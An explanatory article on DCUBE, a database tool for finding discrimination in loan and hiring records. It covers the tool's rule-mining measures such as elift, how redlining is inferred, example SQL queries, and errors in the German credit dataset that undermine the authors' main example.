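# DCUBE: Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's tool for finding discrimination in databases

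## What DCUBE is and the problem it was built for

DCUBE (short for "Discrimination Discovery in Databases") is software that helps analysts search records of past decisions, such as loans or hires, for groups of people who share a legally protected trait, such as sex, race or age, and who fared worse than others. Salvatore Ruggieri, Dino Pedreschi and Franco Turini, three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, developed the tool and demonstrated it in Indianapolis in June 2010 at SIGMOD, one of the main research conferences on databases. It works on an Oracle database. *DCUBE* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) describes a plan for a hands-on session in which visitors would learn about the legal issues and the layout of the database, then run their own queries. The demonstration received an honourable mention in the conference's demo competition, according to *Sigmod'10 Best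 Demo Award Competition*, a notice from KDD Lab, the Pisa data-mining laboratory to which all three belonged.

Laws in the United States, the European Union and many other places forbid lenders, employers and landlords to treat people worse because of traits such as sex. The evidence in a dispute is often a statistical test. If someone suspects that a bank turns women away, for example, an analyst compares the bank's refusal rates for women and men. In *The discovery of discrimination* (2013), a chapter in *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (edited by Custers, Calders and colleagues), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini accept that available statistics can check such a suspicion, but they saw a need for a way to discover discrimination that nobody had yet thought to look for.

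### Why an overall comparison misses cases

A lender's figures for women as a whole may look fair even if the lender almost always refuses a small group of them. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, give the example of older women who want a car loan. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10,000 women apply for credit and 100 of them are such applicants. The lender refuses 90 of these 100, but would have refused 20 if it had treated them evenly. The extra 70 refusals raise the refusal rate for all women by 0.7 percentage points, which few analysts would notice.

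The comparison is easy once the analyst knows to look at older women and car loans, but finding that combination is hard because there are so many others. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini use as their running example a public dataset of 1,000 customers of a German bank, described by 20 attributes such as age, job, housing and purpose of the loan. If each attribute had just four possible values, and a description of a group could specify one value or leave the attribute out, there would be 5 to the power of 20 possible descriptions, or about 95 trillion. Most would fit nobody in the data, but an analyst working by hand cannot know in advance which of the others matter.

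Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini approached the problem with data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large sets of data. They acknowledge that people generally regard data mining as a threat to fair treatment, and they agree that it can be one. If employers have kept pregnant women out of certain jobs, a model trained on those employers' records is likely to pick up the association between pregnancy and rejection and repeat it in its recommendations. But the same association can help someone expose the practice, provided that the mining program reports it openly. The method applies equally to decisions by people and by automatic systems, since it needs only the record of who applied and what happened.

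### Rules, support and confidence

The records form a table with one row for each decision and one column for each attribute. An *item* is an attribute together with one of its values, for example "city = New York" or "sex = female". From the table, a mining program extracts *classification rules*, which have the form

A, B → C

where A is the protected group, B is the context (the other conditions within which the analyst compares people) and C is the decision. In "sex = female, purpose = new car → credit refused", the group is women, the context is applications for new-car loans, and the decision is refusal. The context may contain several items or none. The group may also combine traits, as in "older women", because the authors treat any overlap of two protected groups as a protected group in its own right.

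A "rule" here is a regularity in the records, and it may hold for most of the matching cases or for very few. Nobody at the bank need have written it down or followed it knowingly. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini call a rule "potentially discriminatory" if it names a group that the law protects. The term applies before anyone has looked at how the group fared.

Two numbers describe how a rule fits the data. *Support* is the share of all records that match every part of the rule, including the decision. *Confidence* is the share of the records matching the rule's conditions that also carry its decision. Writing X for the conditions, A and B together:

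confidence(X → C) = support(X, C) / support(X)

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini illustrate the use of these numbers with an invented lender in New York City. The rule "race = black, city = New York → bad credit" has a confidence of 75%. Without the race item, the rule "city = New York → bad credit" has a confidence of 25%. They treat "bad credit" as a refusal, so the lender refuses three-quarters of its black applicants in the city and one-quarter of all its applicants there, a ratio of three.

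The example gives no head counts, so suppose the lender has 1,000 records, 400 of them from New York City, and 40 of those 400 applicants are black. If the lender refused 30 of the 40, the first rule has a confidence of 75% (30 of 40) and a support of 3% (30 of 1,000). If it refused 100 of the 400, the second rule has a confidence of 25%. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini call the ratio of the two confidences, here 3, the *extended lift*, or elift. The 400 include the black applicants, so elift compares black applicants with all applicants in the city, not just those who aren't black. It is one of several measures that DCUBE offers.

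Before the search begins, the user sets a *minimum support*, and the program ignores any combination of items that falls below it. This makes the search feasible because the program can also skip every more specific version of that combination, since adding a condition to a description can't enlarge the group that fits it. In discrimination analysis, the minimum also has a legal meaning, according to the 2013 chapter. The support of a rule that ends in refusal counts the members of the protected group whom the decision-maker turned down, so a minimum support is a minimum number of people who may have suffered discrimination. In a file of 1,000 records, a minimum of 1% means at least ten such people.

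The German data show why the choice of minimum support matters. One rule that Ruggieri and colleagues report concerns women over 52 who were not single and wanted credit for a used car. All of them were in the bad credit class, compared with 16.5% of everyone who asked for credit for that purpose. But the rule's support is 0.3%, which in this dataset is three women, too few to be strong evidence of a pattern. Yet a minimum support of 1% would have excluded the rule from the results, and an analyst would have had no chance to pull the three files and read them.

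Lowering the minimum also produces many other rules. At 1%, Ruggieri and colleagues obtained about 2.7 million rules from the 1,000 records, of which 1.45 million included a protected group. At 0.3% they obtained almost 36 million, of which 20 million included a protected group. An ordinary PC of the time took less than nine minutes to turn the frequent combinations of items into the larger set of rules, but a person could not read even the smaller set. Mining alone therefore replaces an impossible number of groups to check with a very large number of rules to sort. Ruggieri and colleagues later designed DCUBE for this sorting.

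### Direct and indirect discrimination

Anti-discrimination law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait, as when an employer will not hire women. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a seemingly neutral requirement or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's standard example is redlining, in which a lender refuses people from a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The lender's criterion is the address, but the refusals mainly affect that minority.

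Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini base their procedure on this legal distinction, but they draw the line slightly differently, according to whether the records contain the protected trait. If the trait is recorded, the analyst can mine rules of the form A, B → C and see the disadvantage directly in them, which they call direct discrimination discovery. A rule found this way does not establish that the discrimination was direct in the legal sense. A lender that looks only at addresses will also produce a high refusal rate for black applicants in any file that records race. In a footnote to the 2013 chapter, they note that their direct method picks up the effects of both direct and indirect discrimination.

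The harder situation is a file without the trait. Lenders often do not record race, and in many countries they may not collect it. The analyst then has to infer the missing rule from the rules that are available and from outside information such as a census. The authors continue their New York example to show how. Suppose the lender refuses 95% of applicants from the neighbourhood with postal code 10451, and census data put the black share of its residents at 80%. Take 100 applicants from there. The lender accepted five. Eighty of the 100 are black, and even if all five successful applicants were among those eighty, the lender still refused 75 of the 80, or about 94%. In general, if the refusal rate in the neighbourhood is γ and the minority's share of it is β, the refusal rate for the minority there is at least

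1 − (1 − γ) / β

which gives 1 − 0.05/0.80 = 0.9375. Set against the 25% refusal rate for the city as a whole, the figure is about 3.7 times as high, and the analyst has reached it without a single record of anyone's race.

The arithmetic is correct, but the bound assumes that 80% of the applicants are black, whereas a census counts residents. If black residents of the neighbourhood seldom apply to this lender, their share of applicants is lower, and so is the bound. At a share of 10%, the formula guarantees only that the lender refused at least half of them. The calculation also doesn't show that black applicants did worse than their white neighbours, since the lender refused nearly everybody in the area. It does show that a neutral-looking criterion harms mostly one group, which is the pattern that the law on indirect discrimination addresses.

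### The work behind the tool

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had been working towards DCUBE for about two years. *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008), presented at the KDD data-mining conference that August, introduced the idea of a discriminatory classification rule. It focused on rules that a bank might mine and then use to decide on credit, and showed that deleting the protected attributes from the data did not guarantee fairness, because someone with background knowledge could still connect the remaining rules to a protected group. This was the first formal statement of the redlining argument. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009) addressed how much worse a group has to fare for the difference to count as discrimination. It drew a set of measures from existing laws and regulations, added tests of whether a difference was larger than chance would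 explain, and proposed repairing discriminatory rules in an automatic classifier by correcting their confidence.

DCUBE's direct forerunner was LP2DD, a system built in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and definitions and the computer derives what follows from them. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini first presented LP2DD in *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (2009) as a way to examine automatic decision systems. The user runs a pool of cases through the decision system, mines rules from its decisions, then applies legal concepts to those rules as logical definitions. Their longer journal version, published under the same title in 2010, widened the scope to historical records of decisions in general and also covered policies that favour a disadvantaged group and the arguments an accused decision-maker might make in reply. *Data Mining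 for Discrimination Discovery* followed in May 2010, a month before the SIGMOD demonstration. It extended the 2008 paper with full proofs, a second method for inferring hidden discrimination and larger experiments, including the rule counts given above. DCUBE took over the concepts of this earlier work and moved the analysis into a database, where anyone who knew the standard query language SQL could carry it out.

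The publications present the method and the tool as joint work by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, without specifying who contributed what, so no part of DCUBE can safely be attributed to Turini alone. He graduated in computer science from Pisa in 1973, worked on the design and formal semantics of programming languages and on data mining, and directed the university's computer science department from 2010 to 2016, according to KDD Lab's *Turini Franco*. All three later worked with Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues on *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), which classifies ways to explain decision systems that hide their internal logic from the user.

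## How DCUBE measures unequal treatment

To measure how a group fared, an analyst first sets aside every record outside the rule's context. For a rule about women and new-car loans, that leaves only the applications for new-car loans. The analyst then counts those records by group and by decision:

| | Denied | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | a | b | n₁ |
| Everyone else | c | d | n₂ |
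| Whole context | m₁ | m₂ | n |

The counts give three refusal rates: p₁ = a/n₁ for the protected group, p₂ = c/n₂ for everyone else, and p = m₁/n for the whole context. p₁ is the confidence of the rule "A, B → denied", and p is the confidence of the rule "B → denied".

### Seven measures

In the 2013 chapter, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini define seven ways to compare these rates, and DCUBE includes all of them. Four compare the protected group with everyone else. The *risk difference* subtracts one refusal rate from the other, and the *risk ratio* divides them. The *relative chance* compares approval rates. The *odds ratio* compares the odds of refusal, which are a/b for the protected group and c/d for everyone else. The other three, the "extended" measures, replace p₂ with the average p. One of them, the extended ratio p₁/p, is the elift from the New York example.

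Two invented lenders show how far the measures can diverge. Lender X refuses 2% of the protected group and 1% of everyone else, while Lender Y refuses 90% of the protected group and 80% of everyone else. The protected group makes up half of the applicants at each lender, so the overall refusal rate is 1.5% at X and 85% at Y.

| Measure | Formula | Value when the rates are equal | Lender X | Lender Y |
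|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | 0 | 1 point | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₂ | 1 | 2 | 1.125 |
| Relative chance | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Odds ratio | p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) | 1 | 2.02 | 2.25 |
| Extended difference | p₁ − p | 0 | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Extended ratio (elift) | p₁ / p | 1 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Extended chance | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.67 |

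All seven measures show the protected group at a disadvantage with both lenders. They will always match on this, since each shows a disadvantage exactly when p₁ is larger than p₂, but they differ in which lender they rank as worse. The risk ratio ranks X as worse, because members of the protected group are twice as likely as others to be refused there. Yet 98% of the group still get their loans at X, against 99% of everyone else. At Y the refusal rates look similar, but members of the protected group are only half as likely as others to get a loan.

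Elift has a further peculiarity, which comes from comparing a group with an average that includes the group itself. If s is the group's share of the context, then

elift = RR / (s × RR + 1 − s)

where RR is the risk ratio. However badly a lender treats the group, elift can never exceed 1/s. For a group that makes up half of the applicants the ceiling is 2, and for one that makes up 90% it is about 1.1. Elift therefore works best for small minorities and can hide severe treatment of a large group.

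### The threshold α and the choice of measure

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini have the analyst choose a threshold, α, for how large an elift matters. A rule is *α-discriminatory* if its elift is α or more and *α-protective* if its elift is lower. With α set at 3, the New York rule, whose elift is exactly 3, is α-discriminatory. The analyst can set a threshold for any of the other measures in the same way, except that for relative chance and extended chance, low values are worrying.

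The elift also depends on whether one counts refusals or approvals. Ruggieri and colleagues report a group of 13 in the German credit data, 11 of whom (84.6%) were in the good credit class, compared with 96.3% of the whole context. The elift for good credit is therefore an unremarkable 0.88, but the elift for bad credit is 4.15, because 15.4% of the group were in the bad class, compared with 3.7% overall. To catch such cases, Ruggieri and colleagues define a stricter test, *strong α-protection*, which applies the threshold to the larger of the two elifts.

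In their 2013 chapter, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini found no general agreement among legislators on which measure to use. They report that UK law refers to the risk difference, the EU Court of Justice has given more weight to the risk ratio, and US laws and courts mainly use the relative chance, or selection rate. The best-known numerical threshold is the American four-fifths rule, under which authorities generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Lender X, at 0.99, passes, and Lender Y, at 0.5, fails. The chapter attributes the rule to the Equal Pay Act, but it comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for decisions about jobs, not loans.

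Other supposed legal thresholds have less basis in law. *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, gives a difference of 5 percentage points as the limit in Britain's Sex Discrimination Act 1975, but the Act contained no such figure. Its test for indirect discrimination was whether the proportion of women who could comply with a requirement was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men who could. Analysts usually have to set α by their own judgement because no legislature has specified a value.

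The choice of measure also decides which cases anyone looks at. An analyst with millions of rules will rank them and read only the top of the list. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, checked how much the lists have in common. They mined the German credit data with a minimum support of 2%, took the 1,000 highest-ranked rules under each measure and compared the results. The risk ratio and the relative chance, their EU and US measures, had the fewest rules in common of any pair. (Their conclusion assigns the two measures to the opposite jurisdictions, apparently by mistake, since the body of the paper and the later chapter agree with each other.)

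Some of the omitted rules showed large disparities. A risk ratio of 2.1 was enough to enter the top 1,000 by that measure, but ranking by relative chance left out a rule with a risk ratio of almost 7.8. Ranking by risk ratio left out a rule with a relative chance of 0.43, far below four-fifths.

Replacing "everyone else" with "the average" changed the list just as much. A rule with a risk ratio of 9.5, the highest in the data, did not make the top 1,000 by elift, where the cut-off was 1.23. By the formula above, that can happen only if the "protected group" made up at least 79% of the rule's context. Pedreschi and colleagues also found that agreement between the lists fell quickly as they lowered the minimum support. This is a drawback for a tool meant to find small groups, because they appear only when the minimum support is low.

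### A worked example and the role of chance

The 2013 chapter gives full counts for one example from the German data. Among applicants who wanted credit for a new car, the authors report that the bank refused 13 of 47 female foreign workers (27.7%), compared with 17.5% of all applicants. The elift is 0.277/0.175 = 1.58, near the top of their ranking. They present the rule as a discovery made with the method in real data.

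Thirteen refusals are few enough for luck to matter. At the average rate, the bank would have refused about eight of the 47, so the whole finding rests on five extra people. A simple test of the kind that Pedreschi and colleagues added to their measures in 2009 fits the example. Treat 17.5% as a fixed rate and ask how many standard errors separate it from the group's rate:

z = (0.277 − 0.175) / √(0.175 × 0.825 / 47) ≈ 1.8

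The usual threshold for z is 1.96, so the result falls just short. If each of the 47 had a 17.5% chance of refusal, 13 or more would be refused by chance about 6% of the time. The test is slightly too cautious because the 17.5% includes the 47 themselves. Comparing them with the other applicants would give a higher z, perhaps a little over 2, depending on how many others there were. The example on its own is therefore borderline evidence of a difference.

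A program found this group by examining an enormous number of groups, and Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini picked the rule from near the top of the resulting list. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 groups of this size at a bank that treats everybody alike. About 56 of them will show a gap at least this large against the group by luck, and those 56 will be at the top of the ranking. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the 1,000 groups down to 5%, the analyst would have to accept only gaps that luck alone would produce in at most 1 in 20,000 groups. In a group of 47, that means about 20 refusals instead of 13. The German data yielded far more than 1,000 rules about protected groups: 1.45 million. Many of these describe nearly the same people, so false alarms will tend to come in clusters, but the overlap does not reduce their expected number.

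Very small groups produce the most extreme values. Ruggieri and colleagues report a rule with an elift of 9 for people with large savings who had been in their jobs for between one and four years. Of the 18 people in this group, two were in the bad credit class, and both were over 52.

Ranking rules by statistical significance instead of elift would push such cases down, but Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini point out that significance reflects the size of the group as well as the severity of the treatment. If a lender's average refusal rate is 20%, z is 2.5 when it refuses 21% of a protected group of 10,000, and 2.4 when it refuses five people in a group of ten. The first case would rank higher, although the second group fared far worse. A better remedy is to use the search only to form suspicions, then test each one on records not used in the search, such as the following year's decisions.

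### What the German records contain

The example has a more serious problem than chance. The German credit file, which researchers have used for decades to test credit-scoring methods, came with a faulty description. Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, compared it with German-language sources and published a correction in 2019, nine years after the DCUBE demonstration. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the page for her corrected version, the older file has severe errors in its coding information. Three of the corrections directly affect the 47 "female foreign workers" and their 13 "refusals".

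The bank lent to all 13. The file is a sample of loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and "bad" means that the borrower failed to comply with the credit contract. The UCI Machine Learning Repository already hinted at this on its page for the original file, where it tells users to treat mistaking a bad customer for a good one as five times worse than the reverse. That makes sense only if "bad" describes the customer and not the bank's decision. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini nevertheless read "bad" as "credit denied" throughout. Data on how borrowers behaved cannot show whom a bank rejected. A bank that held women to a stricter standard would tend to lend only to the safest of them, so its female borrowers would, if anything, default less often than the men.

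We also can't tell which of the 47 were women. The file records sex and marital status in a single variable, and single men have the same code as women who were or had been married. Grömping concluded that sex cannot be recovered from it. For the same reason, the three "women over 52" in the previous section may have been single men.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in research on fair algorithms, reports that the old description also reversed the code for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a German bank appeared to be German. The "protected group" of foreign workers actually consisted of the borrowers who were not foreign workers, which was nearly everyone. This probably explains how the 2012 comparison could find a protected group that made up at least 79% of its context. The survey adds that many researchers still extracted sex from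 the combined variable years after the correction came out.

Even the meaning of the loan purpose codes is doubtful. In the original description, code 0 is "new car" and code 1 is "used car". In the corrected version, code 0 is "other", code 1 is "new car" and code 2 is "used car". Raco counts 234 loans under code 0, 103 under code 1 and 181 under code 2 in *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, a set of course slides based on the corrected data. Of these, 89 of the code 0 loans (38%) and 17 of the code 1 loans (16.5%) are bad.

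The second figure is the rate that Ruggieri and colleagues gave for used cars in 2010, which MPI-SWS's slides round to 17%. That number is right, but the cars were new. The chapter's 17.5% for new cars matches neither code. A rate of 27.7% would be below the 38% average that the file shows for what the authors would have called new-car loans, giving an elift of 0.73. The count of 13 out of 47 may come from the same unexplained selection of records as the 17.5%, so we can't conclude that the group did better than average, but the example cannot be relied on.

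Whoever assembled the sample included far more bad loans than the bank's business really produced, 300 in 1,000, and this changes most ratios. Suppose 6% of one group and 3% of another default, a risk ratio of 2. If a file keeps every bad loan but only a tenth of the good ones, the default rates in the file become 39% and 24%, and the risk ratio falls to 1.65. The odds ratio stays at 2.06 because b and d shrink by the same factor, which cancels out. For a sample like this, the odds ratio is therefore a better choice than elift.

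This doesn't undermine the formulas, rule counts or running times that Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini reported, because the program does the same calculations whatever the codes mean. But it does remove their main real-world evidence that the method had found discrimination. They worked from the description available at the time and could hardly have known about the reversed code, though the meaning of "bad" was questionable even then.

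### What the redlining bound measures

The measures so far require data on who belongs to the protected group. For redlining, where that data is missing, the analyst instead uses the lower bound from the previous section, p₁ ≥ 1 − (1 − γ)/β, which assumes that every successful applicant from the neighbourhood belongs to the minority.

In the 2013 chapter, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini apply this to a job case modelled on *Hussein v Saints Complete House Furniture*, in which a Liverpool furniture store would not consider applicants from a particular postal area. In their invented figures, the store turns away 99% of applicants from the area, 80% of the area's residents are black, and the refusal rate across Liverpool is 9%. The bound is 1 − 0.01/0.8 = 0.9875, so the store refuses at least 98.75% of black applicants from the area. Dividing that by the city's 9% gives an elift of at least 10.97.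 The highest possible value with a 9% average is 11.1.

The same argument applies to the area's white residents. If they are the other 20% of applicants and get all the successes, the store still refuses at least 1 − 0.01/0.2 = 95% of them, an elift of at least 10.6. The risk ratio between the area's black and white applicants must therefore be between 0.99 and 1.05. The figure of 10.97 measures the burden of living in that postcode and contains almost no information about race.

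To find a racial gap, the analyst has to look at the whole city and know where the black applicants live. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the store, 1,000 of them black, and 500 of the applicants come from the postal area, 400 of them black. The store refuses 495 applicants from the area (99%) and 405 of the 9,500 from elsewhere (4.3%). Even if it treats black applicants the same as others within each part of the city, it refuses about 42% of all black applicants and 5% of all others, because 40% of the black applicants live in the postal area and only about 1% of the others do. If black applicants were no more likely than others to live there, the store could still refuse 99% of the area's applicants without creating a racial gap.

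## How the database works and what an analyst can ask it

DCUBE's Oracle database stores classification rules that a mining program has extracted from the decision records. Before querying it, the analyst has to prepare the records, decide which traits count as protected and set a minimum support, and these choices limit what later queries can find.

### Preparing the records

The mining program treats every value as a label, so the analyst must first divide numbers such as age and income into ranges. In the German credit data, Ruggieri and colleagues split age at 30.2, 41.4 and 52.6 years, which is why their examples concern people "over 52". In a second dataset, from a data-mining competition at the 1999 PKDD conference, they chose ranges with about the same number of people in each, and the oldest group began at 56.5. Neither cutoff for the oldest group comes from a law; American employment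 law, for instance, protects workers aged 40 and over.

A badly placed boundary can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender refuses half of its applicants over 60 and 20% of everyone else. If 40 of the 100 applicants over 52 are also over 60, the lender refuses 32 of the 100, and the risk ratio is 1.6 for the "over 52" group, compared with 2.5 for applicants over 60. The decision also has to be a category, so an analyst who studies wages or interest rates must first sort them into bands. MPI-SWS's lecture slides list this requirement as a technical limitation of the method.

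The analyst then lists the protected traits. For the German data, Ruggieri and colleagues listed women who were not single, people over 52, foreign workers, and a job category that combined unemployed people with unskilled non-residents. An authority can also add a column that the lender or employer never recorded, such as whether an applicant was pregnant. The program uses the list to divide each rule's conditions into group and context. Any combination of protected traits also counts as protected, so each rule can be divided in only one way.

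### Extracting the rules

The extraction begins with an ordinary program that finds frequent combinations of items, and many free versions are available. Ruggieri and colleagues wrote two procedures to process its output. The first, ExtractCR, reads the combinations in order of size and turns each one that includes a decision into a rule. In the New York example, the combination "black, New York, refused" has a support of 3% and "black, New York" has a support of 4%. ExtractCR divides the first by the second to get a confidence of 75%. It then files the rule by whether it names a protected group and how many items its context contains.

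For each rule about a protected group, the second procedure, CheckAlphaPDCR, looks up the matching rule without the group, here "New York → refused", which has a confidence of 25%. It divides the confidence of the rule about the group, 75%, by this 25% and reports that rule if the result reaches the threshold α. The matching rule is always available, since a shorter description cannot have lower support than a longer one. Neither procedure needs to reread the original records.

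Ruggieri and colleagues timed both procedures on the German data, using a quad-core PC with 4 GB of memory:

| Minimum support | Frequent combinations | Rules with a protected group | Other rules | ExtractCR | CheckAlphaPDCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 million | 1.45 million | 1.27 million | 38 s | 13.5 s |
| 0.5% | 26.8 million | 6.4 million | 5.3 million | 163 s | 55 s |
| 0.3% | 79.0 million | 20.0 million | 15.9 million | 519 s | 165 s |

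These times are for the earlier stand-alone Java programs, not DCUBE, and exclude the initial search for frequent combinations. Between the top and bottom rows, the number of combinations grows twelvefold and the total time about thirteenfold, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of combinations.

Lowering the minimum support produces more rules, but the extra ones often describe very few people. In the PKDD file, which has 827 cases and 15 attributes, a minimum support of 0.3% produced a rule about older people in high-crime districts who had no credit card and a loan of 30 to 42 months. They had trouble repaying 6.17 times as often as others in the same situation. The published support and confidence correspond to six such people, three of whom had trouble repaying.

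Ruggieri and colleagues point out that the PKDD file records behaviour, not decisions, so it cannot reveal discrimination by the bank. They use the file to warn that a bank could turn rules drawn from it into a policy of refusing older applicants. They do not apply the same caution to the German file.

### Why the authors moved the rules into a database

In their chapter for Custers and colleagues, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini explain that they first wrote stand-alone programs for the best performance. They then redesigned the system around Oracle so that more people could use it, and added functions, procedures and ready-made SQL to the stored rules. SQL is the dominant language for querying databases, and database administrators already know how to store large tables, speed up queries and move data between formats. The chapter also describes the search for discrimination as an interactive,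 iterative process in which an analyst asks a question, looks at the answer and asks a narrower one. With the rules in a database, each new question needs only a new query, unless it concerns a group too small to have met the minimum support. The database doesn't contain the rule in that case, so the analyst has to mine the records again.

### Questions about direct discrimination

One of the sample questions in the 2013 chapter is how far women were under-represented in obtaining loans. Answering it requires only the rule for women with an empty context. Another is under what conditions black applicants had an elift above 1.8 in a company's recruitment data. For this question, the analyst specifies the group, the decision and the measure, and the database returns the contexts. The query below is one way to write it in SQL. The table and column names are invented, and the query is not DCUBE's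 own code. In it, a, n1, m1 and n stand for the same counts as in the previous section's table of refusals and approvals.

```sql
SELECT context, a, n1,
       (a / n1) / (m1 / n) AS elift
FROM   rules
WHERE  protected_group = 'race = black'
AND    decision = 'rejected'
AND    (a / n1) / (m1 / n) > 1.8
ORDER BY elift DESC;
```

The answer would be a list of contexts, such as "city = New York", each with the number of black applicants the company rejected, the number who applied and the elift. The analyst could add a condition such as "a >= 20" to leave out very small groups, or sort by a different measure.

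Users can add their own measures to DCUBE's seven. Oracle lets users define data types that combine several values with functions, called methods, that calculate something from them. DCUBE has a data type for the four counts in the table of refusals and approvals, so users can add a measure by writing a new method for that type. For example, an analyst might want to know how many members of a group would have avoided refusal at the rate that applied to everyone else. In the New York example, the lender refused 30 of 40 black applicants and 70 of the other 360. At the second rate, it would have refused about eight of the 40, so the new measure would be about 22. Unlike elift, this number grows with the size of the group, so a regulator with limited staff might prefer to use it to start with the cases that affect the most people.

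### Questions about redlining

If the file records postcodes but not race, the analyst can add census figures as further rules and apply the redlining bound from the first section.

To draw a conclusion about a whole protected group, and not just its members in one neighbourhood, the analyst also needs to know what share of the group has the neutral trait. In an example from the German data, Ruggieri and colleagues used being 30 or younger as the neutral trait. They took a narrow context, defined by credit history, savings, current account and length of residence, in which 2.7% of all borrowers and 16.7% of the young ones were in the bad class. They assumed an outside source supplied two more facts about this context: at least 95% of the young borrowers were women who were not single, and at least 70% of such women were young.

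If there are 1,000 young borrowers in this context, about 167 of them are in the bad class. At most 50 of the 1,000 are not in the group of women, so at least 117 of the 167 are. The 950 young women make up 70% of all the women in the group, so there are about 1,357 women in total. At least 117 of these, or 8.6%, are in the bad class, which is about 3.2 times the average of 2.7%. Ruggieri and colleagues could check this result because the file contained the hidden trait, at least as they understood its codes. The true figure was 3.37 times the average.

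This precision depended on outside facts that few analysts would have. Ruggieri and colleagues tested the method more widely by hiding the protected traits and calculating the "outside" facts from the same file, which made those facts exact and very detailed. With a minimum support of 0.3%, they could infer 390 rules for which the larger of the elifts for refusal and approval was at least 4. When they limited the outside facts to at most three conditions each, the highest value they could infer was 2.45, and only two rules reached it. Published census tables usually combine only a few characteristics, so a real analyst's results would be closer to the second.

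With 1.27 million rules from the file and 2.1 million outside facts, the stand-alone program finished the search in 136 to 158 seconds, depending on the threshold. Ruggieri and colleagues expected a real analyst to have only thousands of such facts.

### Questions about affirmative action and favouritism

An analyst can also look for groups that did better than average by searching for rules that end in approval. A university might do this to check that its admissions policy helped black applicants, and a regulator might do it to find out in which cases a bank gave white men its best mortgage rates. The regulator would have to add white men to the list of groups to examine, even though they are not a disadvantaged group.

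The example in the 2013 chapter comes from the German data. Among unemployed applicants, those over 52 had 1.39 times the average chance of being in the good credit class. Because the file records repayment, this can only mean that the older borrowers were more likely to meet the terms of their loans. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini instead suggest that a policy of supporting older unemployed people could explain it.

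The comparison also depends on the list of protected traits. The list in the chapter did not include unemployment, so the program compared older unemployed people with all unemployed people. The authors' longer list from 2010 included it. With that list, older unemployed people would have been the protected group, so the program would have compared them with all borrowers.

An elift of 1.39 for approval is not directly comparable with the values for refusals, because elifts for approval usually have a lower ceiling. No group can have an approval rate above 100%, so the elift for approval cannot exceed 1 divided by the average approval rate in the context. If 90% of applicants are approved, a group whose members are all approved has an elift of only 1.11. The elift can be higher where approval is less common. Ruggieri and colleagues report an elift of 2.14 for women who were not single, among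 recently employed borrowers with no known property and no other party supporting the loan. All of these women were in the good credit class, compared with about 47% of everyone in that context. An analyst who used the threshold of 1.8 from the recruitment example would find that group, but would miss favouritism in any context where more than 56% of applicants are approved. Searching for groups with an unusually low elift for refusal avoids this limit.

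### Whether SQL suits the people who need the answers

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini hoped that DCUBE would appeal to owners of sensitive decision data, government analysts, technical consultants in legal cases, and researchers in law and the social sciences. Many people in the first three groups know SQL or work with somebody who does. For them, a query has an advantage over a series of clicks because it is an exact record of the question. In a legal case, the other side's expert can rerun the query, change one condition and check whether the result still holds.

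Most lawyers would need a consultant to write the queries. To turn "Were women treated worse?" into a query, the analyst has to choose the context, the measure, the threshold and the smallest group worth considering. An analyst can also misread the results of a correct query by forgetting that each row is a rule, not a person. A woman who rents her home and is refused a new-car loan may be counted in the rule about renters, the rule about new cars and the rule about both. An analyst who adds up the refusals in these rows will count her three times.

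SQL also gives little overall picture. MPI-SWS's slides note that the method produces many rules about separate niches, with no general description of who suffers discrimination. Sorting the rows puts the most extreme niches at the top but does not show how they are related.

### DCUBE-GUI and the studies with users

Bo Gao and Bettina Berendt tried to solve this problem with DCUBE-GUI, a graphical tool that displays rules mined by DCUBE. Their paper, *Visual data mining for higher-level patterns* (2011), introduces measures for single items as well as whole rules. A user can therefore start with one trait, such as being a foreign worker, see how strongly it is associated with bad outcomes across the rules, and then look at combinations, such as being young and a foreign worker.

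In *Exploring Discrimination*, Berendt and Preibusch (2012) tested the display on 20 non-experts recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants imagined they were social workers advising clients who wanted a loan. In nine scenarios, they looked at screenshots from DCUBE-GUI and chose what advice to give. Most could identify the traits that raised or lowered a client's risk and pick a suitable recommendation. But the scenarios were deliberately clear-cut and the study included no other tool for comparison, so it does not show that DCUBE-GUI works better than a plain list of rules.

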